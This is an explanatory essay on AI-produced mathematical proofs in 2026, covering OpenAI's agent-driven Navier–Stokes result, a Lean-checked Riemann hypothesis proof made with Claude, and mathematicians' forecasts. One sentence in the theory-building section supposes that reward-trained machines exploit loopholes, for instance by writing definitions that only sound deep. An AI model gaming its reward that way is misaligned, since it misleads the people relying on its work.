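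Epoch AI (2026) also lists solutions to the 68 problems from any other source, with or without AI. By about the end of October, the list covered 17 of the problems. A single attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours is evidently a much harder test than allowing anyone to work on the same problems for two months.

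## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann claims, September to December 2026

On 8 September, a week after Epoch AI launched its set of 68 Erdős problems, OpenAI announced that it had solved the far more famous Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. Until then mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof is far too long for anyone to read.

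### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid, which they treat as continuous and not as a collection of molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point and moment. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, −∇p is the push from differences in pressure, νΔu is friction (the viscosity ν is larger for honey than for water), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid does not compress.

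The Navier–Stokes question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or a blow-up. As Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains, Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the motion stays smooth for at least a short time and that a rougher kind of solution lasts forever. He could not show that the smooth solution does too.

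Infinite speed doesn't require infinite energy. The energy of a swirl of width r and speed v is roughly v²r³. If v = 1/r, a swirl of width 1/100 has a speed of 100, but its energy is only about 1/100. Whether a swirl can shrink like this depends on the relative size of two terms in the equation. The fluid's own motion changes its velocity at a rate of about v²/r, and friction slows it at a rate of about νv/r². The ratio of the first to the second is vr/ν, and if v = 1/r, this is 1/ν however small the swirl becomes. So neither term automatically dominates as the swirl shrinks, and rough estimates like these can't show whether it can keep shrinking this way.

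Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the Clay Institute's official description, which asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

- A: With no outside force, the motion in unlimited space always stays smooth.
- B: The same is true in a space that repeats like a wallpaper pattern.
- C: In unlimited space, some smooth start and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
- D: The same is true in a repeating space.

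OpenAI claims C and D, which expressly allow an outside force, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated it as an open question whether a blow-up under such a force meets the terms of the prize. The force still matters mathematically, because OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without it. The result therefore leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

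### Ten thousand agents

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. People gave statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

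Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also used its Codex system to collect and pass on each group's most useful ideas. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

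The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about 270 each. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars, and Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million for something similar. OpenAI's ten results in August had cost about $2,000 altogether, not counting any failures.

On this account, people at OpenAI managed the search but supplied no steps of the proof. They did have a useful hint from rumours that a Millennium problem had been solved, since even a false rumour of that kind is a reason to spend millions of dollars on the problem. The rumours turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, neither of whom had solved a Millennium problem.

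Both efforts also owed a great deal to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes their technique, which adds together infinitely many layers of fluid motion. Each layer is smooth and has a smooth force, but the total force may not be smooth. Ordinary waves can lose smoothness in the same way when added together. In the sum sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …, each wave is half as high as the one before but twice as steep, and the total is a continuous curve so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. By 2023 the pair had constructed a blow-up for the Euler equations with a rough force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

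### Which people and which models

Press accounts disagree about who solved what. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* credits "an opaque combination of Anthropic and OpenAI models" with solving the Millennium problem, while another article in Scientific American mentions only Anthropic's models in connection with Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. The statements that OpenAI and Buckmaster published are clearer:

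| Blow-up result | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Anthropic's Claude and several OpenAI models |
| Euler, no outside force | Bubeck's team at OpenAI | OpenAI's unreleased model |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force | Bubeck's team at OpenAI | OpenAI's unreleased model, with GPT-6 Astra for the Lean version |

Buckmaster and Alpöge also had a proof of an easier version of Navier–Stokes but had not finished verifying it. Alpöge worked with Buckmaster in his spare time, so Anthropic as a company had no part in these results.

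Much of the argument was about how OpenAI had behaved. Buckmaster wrote to the company on 3 September to say that the rumours were probably about him and Alpöge. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports his claim that Bubeck later offered to let him write the paper on the full Navier–Stokes result if Alpöge was not a co-author. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster had also put all his drafts into Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer.

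OpenAI has said publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. A proof assistant can't show where the ideas came from, because it only checks whether an argument is valid.

*Understanding AI*'s main objection holds even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The company heard that other people might be close to a solution and spent millions of dollars to find one first. If everybody did that, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until they published it.

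The mathematics is more settled than the question of credit. As with the August results, anyone can rerun the Lean check, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches Fefferman's. Fefferman said on the day of the announcement that he was thrilled the problem was solved. That is good evidence that the claimed result is of the right kind, but he had hardly had time to study the proof. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, which The Next Web took as a sign of doubt about whether the result qualifies. The bad publicity seems an equally good explanation, and the prize would not have covered the cost of the computing.

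### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), the company published Lean proofs for many of them and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that the manuscripts did not all come from one standard procedure.

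Two of the results concern Millennium problems but don't solve them. One restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can be, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. The other proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture involving a family of shapes called CM abelian varieties. Roughly, the conjecture is about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. The general conjecture is still open.

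OpenAI soon withdrew some of the papers because of mistakes. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, reports this in a CNA commentary, *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), but doesn't say how many or which. Presumably they had no Lean proof. Manderscheid thinks some of the remaining papers would deserve a Fields Medal if they are correct. He also says a human mathematician could not understand most of the 722 papers, often including those that Lean has checked.

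If an expert needed a month to referee each manuscript, refereeing the whole set would take 60 years. Lean proofs greatly reduce this work, but a person comparing one formal statement a day with its paper's theorem would still need nearly three working years.

### The Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function,

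ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

where s can be a complex number. The sum has a value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2. The one nearest the real line is about 1/2 + 14.13i.

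These zeros determine how irregular the prime numbers are. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only about 38,000. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in the count up to x is at most √x·log x/(8π) once x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. A single zero with real part 3/4 would repeatedly push the error up to about x^(3/4) as x grew. For x around 10^100, the error could then reach about 10^75, compared with a limit of about 10^51 if the hypothesis is true.

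The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is

1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …,

where the sign depends on whether the number leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The zeros of this function determine how evenly the primes are split between the two remainders. Up to 100, there are 11 primes with remainder 1 and 13 with remainder 3, and the generalised hypothesis guarantees that the two counts stay close in much the same sense as before. There are similar functions for every other divisor. The zeta function is the simplest member of the family, so the generalised hypothesis implies the ordinary one, but not the other way round.

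Alpöge claims to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. His proof does not cover still wider classes of functions, though he expects to extend it to some of them. Number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and if he is right, these theorems no longer need that assumption.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

In August Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model did not succeed, but it improved a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

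Alpöge's work with Claude ran from 6 October to 16 November and apparently used a different approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

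Mathematicians use derivatives to count the repeats. For example, (t − 2)³ is zero three times over at t = 2, because its first two derivatives are also zero there. But nobody can usefully differentiate a whole number, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge instead used a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. The number of lifts needed is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that he wanted to bound, so a sum of size one million needs about a thousand lifts.

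This outline may be wrong, because Alpöge based it partly on a machine-written summary and warned that his description of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". He seems to have contributed the general direction and Claude the decisive steps, which places the work between an autonomous result like the unit distance proof and a person using a tool for routine work.

He also knew the timing looked bad, because Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. He said the cynical explanation was false. Either way, his motives don't affect whether the proof is correct.

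### Checking a proof that nobody can read

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The 250,000 pages mentioned in news reports are a machine-written draft in ordinary language, which he decided not to publish because it was unreadable.

A person who read 10 pages a day for 250 days a year would take 100 years to finish the 250,000-page draft. A hundred people could divide it and finish in a year, but their verdict would be unreliable. Even if each page had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake they had missed, the chance that they had missed none in the whole draft would be about 1 in 70 billion.

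People could not have written the formal version by hand either. In the 2025 Spektrum article *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalising one page of a textbook proof takes days or weeks, even if Lean already has all the necessary definitions. At a week a page, 250,000 pages would take about 4,800 years.

The check itself was quick. On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, issued a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof of the ordinary hypothesis. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the text, which goes through four criteria:

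1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

The criteria come from a Xena Project blog post dated eight days before the announcement, so probably no one designed them to suit this proof.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical results. In case the original contained malicious code, they then exported the proof to a file with no executable code and ran several checking programs on it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) lists timings by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. One checker accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. A third reached its step limit on five of the files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

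Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's checker is a very different kind of program from Claude, so using it to check Claude's work is less circular than it may sound. The checker is a small piece of code that applies fixed rules, and people have written versions of it in several programming languages. These versions are unlikely to share a bug, but they might share a flaw in Lean's logic. Two of them therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. The proof has to assume this because, by Gödel's second theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency.

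### What people still have to inspect

The Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, reported in September, is a good example of how little of a formal proof people need to read. The theorem is that if n is greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a^n + b^n = c^n. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995, partly with Richard Taylor. It takes up about 130 pages and depends on a vast amount of earlier work. Yet to inspect the formal statement, a reader only has to confirm that "whole number", "plus" and "power" have their usual meanings, and that the statement excludes zero. (Otherwise 0^n + 5^n = 5^n would be a counterexample.)

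The proof uses many difficult objects, such as elliptic curves and modular forms, but nobody has to check that the code defines them correctly in order to trust the theorem. If the code had defined an elliptic curve wrongly, the proof would probably have failed. If the proof had worked anyway, it would be odd, but Fermat's Last Theorem would still follow.

People have more to inspect in the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it mentions the zeta function. In Lean, a sum that does not converge has the value 0 by convention. If somebody had defined zeta by its sum and forgotten to extend it, ζ(0.7) would be 0 and the hypothesis would be false. If they had considered only values of s with a real part above 1, where zeta has no zeros, the hypothesis would be trivially true and a proof would be worthless.

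The definition came from Mathlib, not from Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described work to add the zeta function, the Dirichlet L-functions and a statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult with faulty definitions. Alpöge could still have changed what the words meant somewhere in his 17 million lines, so the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was identical to it.

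People also have to check the axioms, because anyone who assumes a falsehood can prove anything. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Mathlib uses three standard axioms and that a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The command also shows whether anyone has left a "sorry" in place of a proof. Sutherland found only the three standard axioms.

The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few checks were still running on 22 November. One was Sutherland's own run of the full proof through Lean's official checker, although the joint statement already listed that checker among those that had accepted the proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks separately and found no errors. Manderscheid writes that it will be a while before mathematicians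 can be satisfied that the proof is correct, but he does not mention the certification. The evidence that it is correct is already stronger than for most long proofs refereed by hand.

The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The reason was procedural, since the rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

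### Impenetrable, or not yet digested?

In July, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that a major result which "no human can understand and explain" was very close. Four months later, a result appeared that fit this description, at least for the time being. It matches the first of Ruelle's three outcomes, in which people understand a theorem but cannot penetrate its proof. But mathematicians had been working on the proof for only a few weeks, and they may simply need more time to understand it.

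The Navier–Stokes proof is not impenetrable. OpenAI published a version in ordinary mathematical language, and one can picture the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up as it shrinks. The general approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who are available to explain it. Buckmaster and Alpöge's related work on the Euler equations shows that a machine-written proof can be slow to understand even in a favourable case. Buckmaster called the first proof that Alpöge sent him from a language model "the most horrendous" he had ever read. After more than two weeks of continuous work they had a paper, but Buckmaster still described it as slop and apologised for it.

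The Riemann proof is harder to judge. Probably less of it is new than its length suggests. A formal proof has to spell out everything that Mathlib does not yet contain, including theories that specialists have understood for decades. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes Alpöge as saying that the argument contains "an astounding amount of mathematics". A machine that can write 17 million lines also has little need for a shorter route. The outline, if it is right, uses ideas that number theorists already know, so the proof does not seem to fit Ruelle's third outcome, in which the machine's thinking has no structure that people can recognise.

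Halving the draft ten times would reduce it to about 244 pages, roughly the length of a book. Mathematicians shortened the unit distance proof within weeks, and now they can get machines to help. But a short proof may not exist, and Alpöge, who is better placed than anyone to find one, says he doesn't yet understand all of the current proof. Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation for other mathematicians. A readable version would show that people can understand the proof, but it may still be understandable even if no one manages to write one.

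## Which mathematicians expect machines to surpass them, and why others doubt it

The mathematicians below made their forecasts before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 and before the Riemann proof. Most expect machines to become very good at solving posed problems. They disagree mainly about whether machines will also learn to build theories.

### Tsimerman and Gowers

Jacob Tsimerman has given the shortest time scale. He told Quanta Magazine, in the profile *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (23 July 2026), that AI would be "better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". The next day he told Understanding AI that it would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Elsewhere he estimated that AI would surpass mathematicians at proofs within two years and at every part of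 the subject within five. These statements are consistent if by "doing math" he mainly meant solving problems, which would be natural for him, since he most loves solving hard problems and being first.

Tsimerman bases his forecast on how quickly AI has improved. As recently as 2025, AI systems were struggling with school competition problems, and by May 2026 one had disproved the unit distance conjecture. He had once tried to build a counterexample himself, so he knows how hard it was. But we can't tell from a year or so of very fast progress how long it will last.

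He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would be preparing for a career that may not exist. A student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031, about when he expects machines to overtake people in everything. His decision suggests that he believes the forecast, though it doesn't make him more likely to be right. He doesn't welcome the change. The podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after he won the medal, described him as grieving even as he temporarily left academia for OpenAI.

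In 2000 Timothy Gowers gave machines a century to become better than people at proving theorems. By August 2026 he expected models to overcome their remaining weaknesses at this, probably quite soon. That forecast is about proofs and doesn't cover when, if ever, machines will build theories.

Gowers also worries about what happens to mathematical knowledge. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, he imagines a vastly expanded literature with no community of experts who understand any part of it. Most mathematics would then be like decades-old papers that nobody reads any more. This could happen even if all the proofs were readable, because people might not want to read them.

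### Deng, Ellenberg and Tao

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, disagreed with Tsimerman at a press conference on 23 July. He predicted, without giving dates, that AI would help mathematicians rather than replace them. People would still supply the theories, but they would count more and more of the other work as technical detail.

The two medallists could both be right in Siegel's type 1 world, where people can still improve on what a superior machine does alone. But they disagree about theories, since Deng expects people to keep supplying them and Tsimerman expects machines to be better at that too within about five years.

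Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician and popular author, gave an earlier version of Deng's argument in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. He noted that many calculations no longer count as research because a laptop can do them. If machines took over much of today's research, he wrote, mathematicians would "reclassify that research as 'computation'" and keep ahead of the machines.

If "mathematics" means whatever machines can't do, then machines will never surpass people at it, but only by definition. So Ellenberg has to argue that something worthwhile will always be left for people and that they can get to it in time. Getting to it in time may be the harder part if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. A student could spend the several years of a doctorate learning a speciality that machines can't yet handle, and machines could master it before the student graduates.

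AI may also help people learn faster. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that in the past he would have had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether its methods applied to his problem. Now AI points him to the results he needs. That helps him stay ahead of AI, but a person can presumably learn only so fast, and nobody knows of a similar limit for machines.

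Ellenberg thought mathematics would probably be fine unless machines completely surpassed people's mental powers and ended civilisation. He doesn't seem to have considered the case Tsimerman predicts, in which machines surpass people at mathematics and civilisation carries on.

Terence Tao has made a similar argument from history. In *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would do frontier mathematics at least as well as the best mathematicians. Tao thought that within a decade AI could do much of what mathematics students spend their time on and what mathematicians put in their papers. But he expected people to find that this had not been the most important part of their work. A century ago, many mathematicians spent their time solving differential equations that a computer now solves in minutes. A geneticist might once have spent a PhD sequencing a single organism,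 and that sequencing now costs about $1,000. In both fields people moved on to other problems.

In each of these examples, a machine took over one narrow task, and people could use their general abilities elsewhere. We can't tell from them what would happen with a machine that learned new kinds of work as quickly as people invented them. Tao's other reason for expecting partnerships between humans and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer" was that replacing people would take further breakthroughs. Nobody can say when those will come, and he admitted that anything was possible.

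Part of Tao's view has already been tested. He told Patel that fully autonomous attempts were the wrong approach to problems like the Riemann hypothesis, and that he could imagine smart people with extremely powerful AI tools solving one. That fairly describes how Levent Alpöge and Claude worked. It fits OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof less well, since people supplied none of the steps, though the agents did build on human papers. But if building on human papers is enough to make a result a partnership, every result so far is one, and Tao's forecast would be very hard to refute.

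### Litt's changes of mind

Daniel Litt has changed his mind more publicly than anyone. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which makes environments for training AI systems. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes the terms. Litt bet that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to produce papers that met all of these conditions:

- The tools produce them autonomously.
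- Litt judges them comparable to the best few papers published in 2025.
- They cost about as much as human experts would.

He gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, so he stood to lose $3 for every $1 he could win. He would make money on average only if AI's chance of success was below 25%, so he presumably thought it was.

Litt's assessments of existing models were also modest at first. In January 2026, he put their overall performance at about the level of a contest problem (quoted in Alberto 2026). In February, the month of the First Proof challenge, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet, so his estimate had risen from below 25% to above 50% within a year. But he said he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years, thanks to these tools.

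According to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, he had conceded "a major bet" by early August, presumably this one. That was more than three years before the deadline. He wrote that models still seemed unable to do certain kinds of high-quality research, but he expected this to change in "a matter of (not too much) time".

The unit distance proof plausibly meets the first two conditions, since the model found it autonomously and Gowers thought it good enough for a top journal. Cost is less clear. OpenAI's ten August results cost far less than an expert's time, at least if failed attempts are excluded, but the Navier–Stokes proof cost enough to employ a team of mathematicians for years.

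Conceding the bet doesn't commit Litt to any view about theory-building, because a paper can be among the best of its year just for solving one problem. The summary of *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview posted on 1 September, lists theory-building and finding the right questions among the things models still struggle with. This describes the models at the time, so it is consistent with what he wrote in August.

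All of Litt's major revisions have gone in the same direction, so he, like anyone with a similar record, has reason to suspect that his current estimate is still too cautious. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. But three or four revisions are not many, and they all come from a period of unusually fast progress.

### Can machines build theories?

Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates how theory-building differs from solving problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, says the theorem is far more interesting than Goldbach's conjecture because it belongs to a long and rich story. Alex Kontorovich adds that it led mathematicians to discover that, in some number systems, numbers can factorise in more than one way.

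Among the ordinary whole numbers, the only way to write 6 as a product of primes is 2 × 3. Now allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole. Then 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down any further. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind solved this by inventing new objects to factorise, which Dedekind called ideals. There are ideals P, Q and R with the following properties:

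- 2 corresponds to P × P, and 3 to Q × R.
- 1 + √−5 corresponds to P × Q, and 1 − √−5 to P × R.

Both factorisations of 6 are now P × P × Q × R, so there is only one again.

The main reason to think that theory-building will be hard to automate is that somebody has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and a proof assistant can't show which ones are. That decision seems to require taste, and it is not clear what a machine should be rewarded for. For example, in some number systems, numbers can be factorised in more than one way, so no search for a proof of unique factorisation could have succeeded, and somebody had to decide to factorise something else instead.

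Tao told Patel that the value of an idea depends on what people later do with it. Copernicus's theory that the planets move in circles around the Sun was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, so anyone rewarding accuracy would have rejected it. Johann Bode's rule for the distances of the planets did well at first, correctly predicting where Uranus and Ceres would be found, but it was far off for Neptune. Tao concluded that it may never be possible to train a machine to judge ideas the way one can train it on narrower problems.

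Machines also have very little to learn from. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems, but Tao pointed out that we have only one history of science, with perhaps a hundred stories of turning points. He would like a semi-formal language in which a machine could assess whether a conjecture or strategy was plausible. However, machines trained by reward are very good at finding loopholes, and a system rewarded for scoring well with an automatic judge might learn to write definitions that merely sound deep.

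Even people at OpenAI have said that their models fall short here. In June, Sébastien Bubeck said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that the models "don't have broader agendas". After the August results, his colleague Noam Brown, whom Alberto quotes, said that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. These admissions are fairly credible because AI companies usually have reason to exaggerate what their models can do. But Brown also said that attempts at other major problems had failed, apparently including Millennium problems, and less than six weeks later OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result.

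Tsimerman doubts claims that machines will never build theories. He told Understanding AI that people had said machines could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that they could do contest mathematics but would never do research. Tsimerman himself is both a problem-solver and a theory-builder, according to Peter Sarnak, who supervised his doctorate. In 2018, Quanta Magazine reports, Tsimerman and two colleagues proved a conjecture that Phillip Griffiths had made in the 1970s. To do so, they developed a framework called o-minimal GAGA, which gives mathematicians a new way to show that certain spaces have a hidden algebraic structure.

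His reply works well against the view that each new limit must be permanent, but less well as a forecast. Machines passed the earlier limits on clearly stated problems whose solutions people could check. In remarks that Willison (2025) posted, Litt worries about unclear rewards. The famous problems that models have solved since July 2025 hardly test that worry, because people had already stated exactly what to prove or disprove.

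Theory-building can still earn a reward, though, when it helps to solve an existing problem. Kummer used his theory to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. A machine rewarded only for progress on that theorem could have earned its reward by inventing something like ideals. Similarly, o-minimal GAGA helped to prove a conjecture that was already decades old. A machine may have to invent theories to become good enough at solving hard problems.

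Some rewards for building a theory come much too late to be used in training. Class field theory, which grew out of the study of ideals, turned out to be useful for the unit distance problem about a century later, so nobody could have judged it by this application when it was new. Theory-building will therefore probably be harder to automate than problem-solving, and machines may master it later, but that isn't a reason to think they never will.

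Greg Burnham, who works on AI benchmarks at Epoch AI, complained to Understanding AI that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now without trying to work out where it is heading. Several of the doubts above are about the present. Schneier on Security likewise qualifies its defense of human mathematicians with "at least in the short-term". Burnham thinks the evidence so far is consistent with AI either reaching a ceiling or learning to produce genuinely new theories.

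### The argument from Go

People who expect machines to acquire mathematical taste often point to the board game Go. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Strong Go players relied on intuitions that they could not fully explain.
2. Programs nevertheless learned to play better than any of them, largely by playing against themselves.
3. Mathematicians also rely on intuitions that they cannot fully explain.
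4. So programs can learn to do mathematics better than any mathematician.

The first three lines are true, and they show that a machine can learn a skill that people can't put into words. But the conclusion does not follow. Every game of Go ends with a score, and the scoring rules stay the same however strong the players become, so a program can learn from millions of games without anyone having to decide what good play is for.

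Michael Harris thinks the goal of mathematics is to produce heuristics, which gives a reason to reject the comparison altogether. On this view, a proof's value depends on what people learn from it, so finishing one is not like winning a game. A machine could prove every theorem faster than Harris and still not be the better mathematician by his standards. Akshay Venkatesh, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, similarly told Quanta Magazine that he questions whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own work as closer to storytelling.

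This is a good objection to arguing from Go, but it doesn't show that machines can't produce heuristics or tell mathematical stories. One could test a heuristic by giving it to some mathematicians and not to others, then comparing what they proved. The results would be slow and noisy, but they would provide a kind of reward signal. Venkatesh doesn't see why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. He expects machines to change what mathematicians value, so he sees little point in asking whether machines can do what mathematicians value now. This change in values would be another difference from Go, where the aim stayed the same as the machines improved.

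### What would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence for Tsimerman's view would be a definition or framework that a machine introduced without a person suggesting it, and that mathematicians then used on problems it wasn't made for. Such evidence would address Tao's point that an idea's value depends on its future, because it would include how mathematicians later used the idea.

Kontorovich told Quanta Magazine that, a week after an AI model produced the unit distance proof, people used the proof's ideas to settle the sum-product problem, which he called completely unrelated. But the model had found a surprising use for an existing theory, not invented a new one.

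Evidence for the sceptics will take longer to collect, because even people rarely produce important new theories. Suppose that human mathematicians together produce one a year on average, and that machines already do the same, at random times. The chance of seeing no machine theory would still be 37% in a given year and about 5% over three years. Mathematicians also need time to recognise a good theory. The lack of a clear example from a machine by the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence, but if there were still none by 2031, Tsimerman would probably be wrong.

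A quicker test would be to train a model only on mathematics published up to 2010 and see whether it invented anything as useful as perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced soon afterwards and number theorists now use widely. Sceptics would find a success very hard to explain away, but a failure would be less informative, because the model might have invented a good theory whose value nobody could yet see.

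### Who has predicted what

The table shows where the six mathematicians stand on the four claims about machine mathematics. A dash means the statements above contain no forecast either way.

| Mathematician | Better at posed problems | Better at all mathematical work | Self-feeding progress | Unintelligible results | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman | Yes, within two years | Yes, within about five years | – | – | Regrets it and would support a pause |
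| Gowers | Expects the remaining gap to close, probably quite soon | – | – | Fears a literature that no experts understand | Worried, though he long worked on automating proofs |
| Deng | At technical details | No, people will supply the theories | – | – | Optimistic |
| Tao | At much of today's work, within a decade | Not for a long time | – | Yes, at least at first | Enthusiastic about the tools, but would prefer a quieter era |
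| Ellenberg (2014) | Possibly at much of today's research | Probably not | – | – | Relaxed |
| Litt | Yes, soon | Apparently, before long | – | – | Hopeful, but worried that people will stop thinking for themselves |

None of the six predicts runaway progress. Tsimerman comes closest to predicting a mathematical singularity, because he expects machines to become better at everything. But he is extrapolating a trend, which could continue without any feedback. Most of the people who have argued for feedback are outside this group, such as Good and Vinge on intelligence in general, and Szegedy and Huschenbeth on systems that learn from their own proofs. Tao is listed under unintelligible results, but he told Patel that he wasn't very worried about an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because people could take a formal proof apart and study each lemma separately.

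Tsimerman now works for OpenAI, which benefits when people believe that AI will soon be superhuman. But he was already voicing his concerns in May, before he announced the job, and his forecast seems to be part of why he took it. Bubeck and Brown also work for OpenAI, and Besiroglu's company sells to AI developers. University mathematicians have the opposite interest, since their funding and standing could suffer if people thought machines could replace them. Gowers and Litt have checked AI-generated proofs at companies' request, which gave them an early look at the results but is not the same as working for those companies.

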